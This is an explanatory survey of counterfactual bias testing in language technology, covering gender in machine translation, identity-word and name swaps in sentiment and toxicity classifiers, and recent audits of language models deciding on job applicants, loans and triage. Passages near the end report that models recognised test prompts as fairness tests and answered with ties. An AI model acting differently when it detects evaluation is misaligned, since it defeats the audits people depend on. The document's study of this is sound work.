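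All of these tests use artificial sentences built around occupations. To check whether sentences about women get worse translations, Murillo and colleagues also made masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from real texts, changing names where necessary, and translated them into Basque. For most systems, the difference in quality was small and not statistically significant. Four systems seemed to handle men's names better in the English sentences, but this came from a set of 150 comparisons, 17 of them significant, so some of these results are probably due to chance. The large effects in WinoMT may therefore be a poor guide to translation into a language that doesn't mark gender.

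Offering both gendered forms or using neutral wording is better than guessing a person's gender. Google Translate began offering both a feminine and a masculine version of some translations in 2018. *GFG* (2024), a set of tests for Italian, recommends neutral wording if the person's gender is unknown or irrelevant, but not if the source makes it clear. WinoMT can't score either approach properly because it allows only one form per person, and its label for an unclear gender is usually "neutral", which the target languages rarely use for people.

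Most of these tests also can't assess translations about non-binary people, because they recognise only masculine and feminine. *FairTranslate* is an exception. Jourdan and colleagues wrote 2,418 pairs of English and French sentences about 62 occupations, each in a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. The inclusive versions use singular "they" in English and forms like *diététicien.ne* in French. The four language models they tested, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, translated the inclusive versions worst and almost never produced the neutral pronoun *iel*, even when the instructions asked for inclusive language. Jourdan and colleagues don't think this is only because such forms are new in French, since the models also had trouble with singular "they", which is well established in English.

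## Swapping identity words in sentiment and toxicity classifiers

Bias tests for classifiers use the same kinds of swaps as the translation tests, but they compare scores instead of word endings.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, did this on a large scale. They wrote the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 sentences built from templates, and used it to test the entries in SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition to rate the emotion in tweets. Fifty teams sent in 219 submissions, each of which rated anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive the writer feels) from 0 to 1. The teams had to run their systems on the corpus as a second test set but didn't know where it came from, so they couldn't tune their systems to it.

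Seven of the eleven templates contain an emotion word, as in "Latoya feels angry" or "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The other four are neutral, as in "I saw Latoya in the market". The person in each sentence is one of the following:

- one of 40 first names, with ten each for African American women (Latoya), African American men (Darnell), European American women (Katie) and European American men (Josh)
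- one half of ten pairs of phrases, such as "my daughter" and "my son"

To test for gender bias, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared each female phrase with its male counterpart, and the average score for the women's names with the average for the men's. This gave 1,584 comparisons per submission. For race, they compared the averages for the two sets of 20 names, which gave 144. They then applied a paired t-test:

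$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference between the paired scores, $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. Because they ran 438 tests, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

By this standard, 167 submissions (76%) favoured one gender and 186 (85%) favoured one race. The table gives the number of submissions with significantly higher scores for each group:

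| Task | Submissions | Women | Men | African American names | European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

Most submissions rated sentences with African American names as angrier, sadder, more fearful and less joyful, which matches common stereotypes.

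The differences were usually small. In the submissions with a significant result, they averaged 0.03 or less for gender and about 0.01 or less for race, although the largest gap for a single pair of sentences was 0.34. On the four emotion tasks, swapping gendered words changed scores more in the submissions without a significant gender difference, by an average of about 0.04 in each direction. These submissions were brittle without favouring either gender, and most of them also did badly on the real tweets.

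The 85% is weaker evidence of an effect of race than it seems, because every comparison uses the same 40 names. In a system that adds up a weight for each word, two lists of names differ by the same amount in every template, so even a small gap is almost always statistically significant. Two random lists of names would probably often differ significantly too. The significant results show that the systems treat these two lists differently, which may be partly because some names are rarer than others. The match with stereotypes makes an effect of race more plausible, but many submissions used the same word lists and pre-trained models, so the 219 submissions aren't independent evidence.

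Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not establish where the differences came from. A simple baseline that learned only from the competition's tweets gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to European American names, while most submissions did the opposite. The pattern in most submissions therefore probably came from the outside resources that teams added, such as word vectors and emotion dictionaries.

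### Why "gay" raised toxicity scores

The cause is clearer in a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

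About 9.6% of the comments in the test sample were toxic, so these figures imply that nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 11% of those containing "black". A classifier that labelled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would usually have been right on this data, which had too few harmless examples for a classifier to learn the difference between harmless and toxic uses of the word.

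Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented identity words harmlessly. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the researchers balanced the data separately for comments of different lengths. For comparison, they trained a control model on data with the same number of random passages added.

They tested the models on 77,000 template sentences, half harmless ("I am a gay person, ask me anything") and half toxic ("I hate all gay"), with about 50 identity words in turn. Their main measure adds up how far the false positive rate for each word $t$, meaning the share of harmless sentences the model calls toxic, lies from the overall rate:

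$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

This sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the chosen passages and rose to 77.7 with the random ones. The figures presumably add up all ten training runs, since about 50 rates between 0 and 1 can't differ by 74 in total. The average difference per word would then have fallen from about 0.15 to 0.10 with the chosen passages. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. Because the random passages didn't reduce the sum, the drop is good evidence that the imbalance caused part of the bias, but over two thirds of the differences remained.

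A false positive rate depends on the threshold, so Dixon and colleagues also looked for a measure that doesn't. The usual one is AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. But if a classifier adds the same amount to the score of every sentence containing "short", the ranking within that group doesn't change, and neither does the group's AUC. Dixon and colleagues' "pinned" AUC reveals the shift by mixing the group's sentences with an equal number from the whole test set.

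They also distinguish unintended bias from unfairness, which depends on how a website uses the scores. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, the bias silences people who write about being gay. If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the bias gets their comments published sooner.

### Phrases about disability

*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) found a similar problem in Perspective API, Jigsaw's service for scoring comments. "I am a person" scored 0.08 for toxicity and "I am a tall person" 0.03, but "I am a deaf person" scored 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62.

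To measure the effect in real text, they took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for people with disabilities. Phrases that disability and anti-discrimination organisations recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the toxicity score by 0.007 on average. Phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057.

The higher score for the second group may be partly right, since some of those phrases are insulting. The 0.007 is an average over many phrases, and some types of disability had a larger effect. Even so, 0.007 is tiny compared with the jump from 0.08 to 0.44. "I am a deaf person" has few other words that could affect the score, while a Reddit sentence usually has more. Short example sentences are therefore useful for showing that a word has an effect, but they can greatly exaggerate the size of that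 effect in ordinary comments.

Hutchinson and colleagues also looked for causes in a later collection of nearly 2 million labelled comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) had introduced it so that researchers could test for bias without templates. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% overall. Even after balancing toxic and harmless comments, Hutchinson and colleagues found that comments about mental illness were unusually likely to mention homelessness, guns and drugs. Adding harmless examples may therefore not be enough if they are about the same topics.

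### Making the scores equal

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tried to remove the effect of identity words directly. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. They call a classifier fair in this respect if swapping one identity word for another never changes its score by more than a small amount $\epsilon$, and they name this property counterfactual token fairness. To measure how far a classifier falls short, they average the change over all the possible swaps:

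$$\text{CF GAP}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{Unif}[\Phi(x)]}\, |f(x) - f(x')|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score of comment $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the set of versions of $x$ with a different identity word. The gap for a test set is the average gap over its comments.

They compared three remedies:

- Blinding replaces every identity word on a list with the same marker, so that the classifier can't tell them apart.
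- Data augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped and the labels unchanged.
- Logit pairing penalises the classifier during training for scoring a comment and its swapped version differently.

For logit pairing, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\, |g(x) - g(x')|$$

where $J$ is the ordinary training loss, $y$ is the correct label and $g(x)$ is the logit, the number that the network computes before squeezing it into a score between 0 and 1. A larger $\lambda$ makes equal scores more important relative to correct labels.

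Garg and colleagues used 35 identity words in training and kept 12 others for testing. They measured the gaps below on harmless comments of at most ten words from another forum:

| Remedy | Gap, words used in training | Gap, other words | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blinding | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
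| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blinding and logit pairing almost eliminate the gap for the words used in training. Augmentation barely reduces it, probably because it only gives the two versions the same label and doesn't penalise a difference in their scores.

None of the methods does much for words that aren't on the list. Blinding can even create new gaps, because the marker becomes associated with toxicity. After blinding, "Some people are Jewish" scored 0.61, but "Some people are Christian" scored only 0.16 because "Christian" wasn't on the list. Blinding nearly doubled the difference between the two scores, from 0.24 to 0.45. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, a 2022 follow-up, addresses another limit of such methods by considering comments that contain several identity words.

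Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 with every method, but it barely reflects performance on the minority of comments that mention an identity. On those comments, the methods that closed the gap wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones but missed more toxic ones.

### When the scores should differ

Part of this loss was unavoidable, because swapping an identity word sometimes changes whether a comment is an insult. "That's so gay" is a common insult online and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that gives both the same score must be wrong about one of them. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and point out that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

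They expected that swapping identity words would rarely make a harmless comment toxic, though it can, as when "black power" becomes "white power". Swaps more often make toxic comments harmless, because a comment that is toxic only because of the group it attacks will usually be harmless when it names another group. They therefore applied the penalty only to harmless comments, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Logit pairing had made the vectors of the identity words much more similar (their average similarity rose from 0.25 to over 0.8), so the classifier treated the words similarly in all comments, including toxic ones.

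In the test set, the classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals. Perhaps the baseline had caught many of the other 56 only because an identity word pushed a borderline score over the threshold.

### The trouble with templates

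Template sentences avoid most asymmetric cases because the researcher chooses the rest of the sentence. For example, "I am a gay person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever identity word replaces "gay". Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that templates introduce a different distortion.

They trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families, to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They then tested the models on three sets of templates about race. One has sentences like "It was a splendid show of White heritage", the second adds a race to descriptions of occupations ("A White cartoonist is a person who..."), and the third makes short statements about a person. For each group $g$, they calculated

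$$d_g = \text{FPR}_g - \overline{\text{FPR}}$$

where $\text{FPR}_g$ is, for example, the share of the group's positive and neutral sentences that a model labels negative, and $\overline{\text{FPR}}$ is the average over the groups. This is close to one term of Dixon and colleagues' sum, but it keeps the sign, so it shows which groups do worse.

On the first set, most models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative more often than average. On the occupation set, every model wrongly labelled such sentences as positive less often than average. The results often resembled those for African Americans. The pattern also appeared, less precisely, when Kohankhaki and colleagues asked six models for the sentiment without training them on the task, so training on the task can't be the cause.

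They attribute this to markedness rather than to prejudice against White people. Markedness is the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it differs from an assumed default. American writers often mention that a president is Black but rarely that one is White, so "a White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase for a model trained on their text. In further tests, "heterosexual" showed a similar pattern, and words for men showed it less clearly.

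This hypothesis is plausible but untested. Testing it properly would require training a model from scratch on text that mentions everyone's race equally often. Judging by the numbers of sentences, the White group also seems to have had only one adjective, compared with two or three for some other groups, so the result may depend partly on quirks of the word "white". These models do label sentences that identify people as White as negative more often, but it is doubtful that this shows how they treat text about White people in general, which rarely mentions their race.

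But markedness doesn't explain the results for "gay". It should make "straight" or "heterosexual" look worse, but Garg and colleagues' baseline gave the sentence with "straight" a score of almost zero. Dixon and colleagues also had independent evidence from the word counts in the training data.

The results also depend on the exact wording of the template. *Quantifying Social Biases* (2022) reworded templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning. In sentiment analysis, 33% of the reworded templates led to a different conclusion about gender bias. In toxicity detection, measures of bias changed by up to 127%. A slight change of phrasing could therefore change which of two classifiers a developer judges to be less biased.

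Templates are still useful for finding a specific fault and for checking whether a repair has worked, as Dixon and colleagues did, especially if there are no labelled real comments to test on. They are poor evidence of how large a bias is in practice, or of which group a model treats worst. Kohankhaki and colleagues recommend including a version that doesn't mention the group ("a CEO" as well as "a White CEO"). Hutchinson and colleagues' example sentences do this, with "I am a person" and even "I am a tall person" for comparison. Testers can also swap names in real comments, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did, and compare the effect with that of a harmless rewording, as Yang and colleagues propose.

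A language model may also respond differently if the prompt is obviously a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) examines this for gender bias and recommends making test prompts less recognizable. Most template sentences look like tests, since few people would write "The conversation with Latoya was vexing".

### Commercial moderation services

Identity words still affected commercial services several years after these studies. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. They found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to detect hate speech. The services wrongly flagged harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as replies that argued against hate speech. They also missed hateful comments that used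 no slurs or group names, particularly those about LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

Both kinds of error fit a classifier that relies too heavily on particular words, so making it less sensitive to identity words would address only the first. HateCheck, an earlier set of tests, found no systematic bias against particular groups in Perspective API, but it didn't include implicit hate speech or dialects. The OpenAI and Google models that Hartmann and colleagues tested were from 2023, so newer ones may do better.

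The services also flagged reclaimed slurs, words that members of a group have taken back and use among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) concludes that automated moderation still doesn't capture how much attitudes to these words vary within and between communities. Swapping identity words can't test for this, because the same sentence may be insulting from one writer and friendly from another.

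## Swapping famous names in real comments: Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis

Prabhakaran and colleagues put famous people's names into real comments to avoid the limits of templates. They call this method Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis. Like other perturbation tests, it needs no labelled data.

They tested two neural classifiers, one for toxicity (scored from 0 to 1) and one for sentiment (−1 to 1). The comments were in English and came from four sources: Facebook posts by politicians, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. The test had three steps:

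1. From each source, pick 1,000 random comments of at most 50 words that contain a pronoun such as "he" or "she", with equal representation of male and female pronouns.
2. Replace one pronoun in each comment with a famous person's name, and repeat this for every name on a list.
3. Score the original comment and all the altered versions.

The names belonged to controversial people, chosen by how often users edit their Wikipedia pages. Such names are more likely than ordinary ones to carry strong associations, which helps demonstrate the method but probably overstates the effect an ordinary name would have.

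Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced pronouns with names because comments that already name someone would be skewed towards the culture that the name comes from. A minor drawback is that a new name can clash with the pronouns left in the comment. Every name goes into every comment, so "She lost her job" can become "Justin Timberlake lost her job", in which "her" seems to refer to someone else.

### Four measures

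In the notation used earlier, $f(x)$ is the score of the original comment. Let $f(x_n)$ be its score with the name $n$ in place of the pronoun. Three of the measures describe scores, each averaged over the comments:

$$\text{ScoreSens}(n) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[f(x_n) - f(x)]$$

$$\text{ScoreDev} = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\text{StdDev}_n\, f(x_n)], \qquad \text{ScoreRange} = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\max_n f(x_n) - \min_n f(x_n)]$$

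ScoreSens measures whether a particular name tends to raise or lower the score. ScoreDev and ScoreRange measure how much a single comment's scores vary across all the names, regardless of which names score higher.

For example, the toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, and the same sentence at 0.80 with Katy Perry, 0.74 with Taylor Swift and 0.69 with Rihanna. These scores have a range of 0.21 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. Calculating ScoreSens also requires the score of the sentence with a pronoun in place of the name. If "I hate her" scored 0.75 (an invented figure), the shift would be +0.15 for Timberlake and −0.06 for Rihanna.

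The sentiment model ranked the singers differently from the toxicity model. Rihanna's sentence had the lowest toxicity score of the four but the most negative sentiment (−0.60), while Katy Perry's had the least negative sentiment (−0.10).

The fourth measure, LabelDist, describes labels. Let $A$ be the set of original comments that score above the toxicity threshold, and $A_n$ the set that do so with the name $n$. Then

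$$\text{LabelDist} = \mathbb{E}_n\left[1 - \frac{|A \cap A_n|}{|A \cup A_n|}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

### How much the names mattered

| Source of comments | ScoreRange: toxicity | ScoreRange: sentiment | ScoreDev: toxicity | ScoreDev: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, public figures | 0.118 | 0.420 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
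| Reddit | 0.107 | 0.376 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| Facebook, politicians | 0.107 | 0.360 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| Fitocracy | 0.103 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.071 |

When only the name changed, the gap between a comment's highest and lowest toxicity scores averaged 0.10 to 0.12. For sentiment scores, the gap averaged 0.36 to 0.42. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names. Its gap is about 3.5 times as large, but the sentiment scale is twice as wide, so relative to the scale the gap is only about 1.75 times as large.

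On Reddit comments, the average shift in toxicity score for individual names ranged from almost −0.02 to more than +0.03. The names of politicians and actors on the list raised the score more than those of musicians and athletes. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that a model learns such associations when a name often appears in hostile text, though they didn't examine the training data.

The highest- and lowest-scoring names on Reddit are thus about 0.05 apart on average, while the range within a comment averages 0.107. These figures would be equal if the same two names were always at the extremes. Part of the effect is therefore a consistent penalty or bonus for particular people, and part depends on how a name combines with the rest of the comment. In the terms used earlier, the consistent part is bias and the rest is closer to brittleness.

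### What LabelDist counts

The toxicity model's LabelDist was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean, roughly, that 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change their label when a name replaces the pronoun.

The Jaccard distance differs from that share. Suppose a model flags 100 comments out of 1,000. After the swap, 10 of them fall below the threshold and 10 others rise above it. Then 90 comments are in both sets and 110 are in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 90/110 = 0.18. But only 10% of the flagged comments have lost their label, and the flip rate over all 1,000 comments is 2%.

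If as many comments enter the flagged set as leave it, distances of 0.10 to 0.40 mean that about 5% to 25% of the flagged comments lose their label. The share would be 10% to 40% only if no comments entered the set. Even 5% could matter to a website that deletes flagged comments automatically.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found it interesting that LabelDist stayed high at strict thresholds, even though names moved the scores of very toxic comments less than those of mild ones (the correlation between a comment's original score and its average change was −0.48). A likely reason is that a strict threshold leaves few flagged comments. If a model flags only 10 of 1,000 comments, and swapping names removes 2 of them and adds 2 others, the distance is 0.33, although only 4 labels have changed.

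### Pronouns, long lists and names with a meaning

ScoreSens compares a name with a pronoun, so it mixes two effects. If $\bar{f}(x)$ is the comment's average score over all the names, then

$$f(x_n) - f(x) = \big[f(x_n) - \bar{f}(x)\big] + \big[\bar{f}(x) - f(x)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how this name differs from the others. The second is the average effect of replacing a pronoun with a name from the list, which is the same for every name. If that effect were +0.02, a person with a ScoreSens of +0.03 would be only 0.01 worse off than the average person on the list, and someone with a score of zero would be better off than average.

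This doesn't affect the gap of about 0.05 between the highest and lowest names, because the shared part cancels out. ScoreDev and ScoreRange aren't affected either, since they don't use the pronoun. LabelDist does, so some of the label changes it counts may have nothing to do with whose name is in the comment.

ScoreRange has a different weakness. Adding a name to the list can widen the range but never narrow it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 2.1 standard deviations with four names, 3.7 with 20 and 5.0 with 100. Two studies with lists of different lengths can therefore report different ranges for equally sensitive models. ScoreDev is safer for such comparisons because it doesn't keep growing as the list gets longer.

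Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, argue against measures that depend on how many groups a test includes, such as the sum of false positive differences that Dixon and colleagues used, which can only grow as identity words are added. They sorted 22 published measures into three families: those that compare pairs of groups, those that compare each group with a background, and those that compare all groups at once. ScoreSens is in the background family, with the original comment as the background, while ScoreDev and ScoreRange compare all the names at once. LabelDist was one of only four measures that didn't fit any family. Under this scheme, a tester could keep ScoreSens but change its background to the average over all names, which would remove the effect of the pronoun.

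A harder problem is that famous names carry meaning, so comparing someone to Hitler is different from comparing them to Gandhi. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that swapping names should sometimes change a score, depending on the sentence. But they argue that trends over a whole collection still indicate systematic bias if the collection covers a wide variety of contexts.

This reply is reasonable for large effects, but less so for small ones. Suppose a name rightly raises the toxicity score by 0.6 in one comment out of 20, because the comment compares someone to that person, and makes no difference in the other 19. Its ScoreSens would be 0.03, about as large as the biggest shifts on Reddit. A tester can't rule this out without reading the comments whose scores moved most. Choosing controversial people makes such cases more likely.

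### Averaging over names

Prabhakaran and colleagues propose two kinds of repair but don't test either. Developers who can retrain the model could swap names in its training data, much as Wang and colleagues later did for translation. Those who can't retrain it could score several copies of each comment with different names and report the average:

$$\bar{f}(x) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} f(x_n)$$

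where $N$ is the list of names. With the four singers, every version of "I hate ..." would then score 0.78. A site with a threshold of 0.8 would have removed the comments about Timberlake and Perry and kept the ones about Swift and Rihanna, but after averaging it would keep all four.

Averaging guarantees that a sentence gets the same score whichever name on the list it contains, which is also what counterfactual token fairness requires for identity words. It has the same drawback, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" would get the same score. It also multiplies the computation needed for scoring by the number of names, and a list of controversial people might push every average up or down.

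### Famous names in language models

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, by Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), is the closest recent successor to this study. They inserted the names of 984 politicians into about 1,000 template sentences for each of four tasks, and did the same with countries and 1,200 companies. Testing 16 open models in three languages with four kinds of prompt produced 1.9 billion data points.

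Their design deals with two of the objections above. Each template contains enough evidence to settle the label, so the name shouldn't matter. For example, a sentence might report that someone's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification, which makes the person not credible, whoever it is. They also compare each name with the average of all the names, not with a pronoun. If $s(e, t)$ is the model's score for the name $e$ in the template $t$, the bias score is

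$$\Delta(e) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{s(e,t) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right]$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the names in that template.

Jacinda Ardern had the highest score of any politician (+0.55) and Donald Trump the lowest (−0.87). Politicians from the centre to the left averaged +0.040, and those on the right and far right −0.052. Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019. When the models judged leadership, however, far-right politicians did slightly better than the rest.

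To check whether templates were a fair substitute for real text, Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the measurement on news articles, tweets and other real sources. For two versions of Llama 3, scores from the real text and the templates had correlations of 0.74 to 0.98. This is much better support than most template studies have, although a language model had first removed confounding details from the real sentences.

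Because the score is divided by the standard deviation, it shows where a name stands among the others but not how far the model's answers move. A model whose answers barely change with the name could therefore have bias scores as large as those of a model whose answers change a lot, as long as the names always rank in the same order. Elbouanani and colleagues report that larger models are more biased, but their measure can show only that larger models rank names more consistently from one sentence to the next. They also note that some differences may reflect knowledge about the world rather than unfairness.

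### Job applicants

Most of the other name-swap studies from 2026 concern hiring and use ordinary names that suggest a race or gender. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to call an applicant for an interview. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans.

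If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White-sounding name got a "yes", $c$ the number in which only the Black-sounding name did, and $N$ the number of pairs, then the average gap is $(b-c)/N$ and the flip rate is $(b+c)/N$. These are the results for six of the models, with the flip rates calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Release | Flip rate | Gap in favour of White-sounding names (percentage points) |
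|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 7.4% | −0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 2.3% | −0.67 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 5.9% | −1.60 |

GPT-oss-120b changed its decision twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but its changes almost cancelled out (1,382 in one direction and 1,421 in the other). A test that reported only the average gap would make it look nearly unaffected by names. Gemma 4 rarely changed its decision, but most of its changes favoured the Black-sounding name.

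Gao and colleagues stress that the direction of the gap has reversed. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names, while every later model they tested either favoured Black-sounding names or showed no significant gap. The evidence about the later models is strong, but GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one tested from 2023, so other models of that time may not have favoured White-sounding names.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examines the flips that cancel out. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of artificial résumés, with each résumé given eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. Two language models then rated from 1 to 10 how well the applicants in a sample of these summaries fitted the job. The researchers calculated the range of the eight ratings, which is the same measure as ScoreRange.

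When the judges were given the résumé itself, the score range averaged 0.53 points for one judge and 0.35 for the other, and some groups scored consistently higher. When they were given only the summary's sentence assessing the applicant, the ranges rose to 0.74 and 0.71, but the groups' scores hardly differed. With a pass mark of 6, changing the applicant's name changed whether the applicant passed in about 9% to 10% of comparisons. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability. It may be unfair to individual applicants, but comparing group averages would miss it.

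Language models can also produce different outputs from the same input, a difficulty that Prabhakaran and colleagues didn't discuss. The range over eight names would then be above zero even if names had no effect. Nghiem and colleagues therefore generated each summary twice with the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a name swap greatly changed the tone of the assessing sentence, a second run with the same name also changed it greatly. So most of the large changes occurred for applications on which the models' output varied greatly even without a swap.

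### Newer models and other decisions

Average differences between groups are hard to find in more recent models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. They asked the models for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons across these formats was significant after correction for the number of tests.

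This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that Qwen3.5 favoured Black-sounding names by about one point. A one-point gap in one of five models would change the pooled average by only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Vohra and Ravikiran also measured average differences, so we can learn little from their result about how often a name changes an individual decision.

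The researchers found that the design of the test mattered at least as much as the names. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect comparable to or larger than any they measured for race. When the four applications differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the result was always a tie. When the researchers asked the models what such a request was for, the usual answer was that it was a test of fairness. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to hide the comparison by including applications of varying quality.

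Order mattered even more in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), which asked five small models which of two first names better fitted a sentence such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025". The odds of choosing the first name offered were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second. The models also tended to choose women's names more often, but Bhetwal and colleagues call the task contrived, and it is hard to say what a fair answer would be when a model must pick one name.

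Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models on individual decisions in ten fields, including lending, insurance and criminal justice. Swapping names or other signs of identity changed 2.2% of the decisions, while trivial edits changed roughly 5%. Changing the source of a claim, for instance from a bank's top analyst to an investor's blog, changed 5.8%. But a reader might reasonably trust the analyst more, so, as with swapping Hitler and Gandhi, a changed decision doesn't necessarily show bias.

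The name effect may be larger in real cases. When Basu and Chakraborty built descriptions from actual criminal records, identity swaps changed 7.5% of GPT-5.2's decisions, compared with 2% on the invented cases. The 2% figure reflects only about 2 changed decisions out of 100, however.

They also tried a repair that doesn't require averaging over names. The language model only fills in a form with facts such as the applicant's credit history and debts, and a fixed program makes the decision. Changes of all kinds became rarer for seven of nine models, including Kimi K2.5, where they fell from 5.5% to zero. For GPT-5.2 they rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it filled in the forms inconsistently.

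### What changes along with the name

Some studies change much more than the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. The models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions than for the female ones, but the versions differed in titles, pronouns and descriptions as well as names. One applicant was "Mrs. Emily Walker", an "understanding" professional, in one version and "Mr. Ryan Allen", a "technical" professional, in another.

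Keita and colleagues then gave 300 of the résumés the same descriptions in both versions. Where they could still detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The descriptive words accounted for the rest, so the full gap is a poor estimate of the effect of a man's name alone.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, separates these influences more finely. One version changes the patient's stated gender but keeps the name, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name. If the decision changes in the second case, the cause must be the particular name or random variation, since race and gender stay the same.

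Swapping only a name still changes the spelling and the subwords. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, compared name swaps with other edits in a search model that scores how well a professional profile matches a query. The average relative change in the score was 0.114 for names, 0.015 for numbers and 0.137 for invented strings of letters. With only five swaps of each kind, the ranking of names and invented strings is uncertain. Still, the invented strings, which suggest no race or gender, moved the score about as much as names did, so the size of the change after a name swap is weak evidence that the model is responding to the person's identity.

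## Is the effect larger than that of any rewording? The paraphrase control

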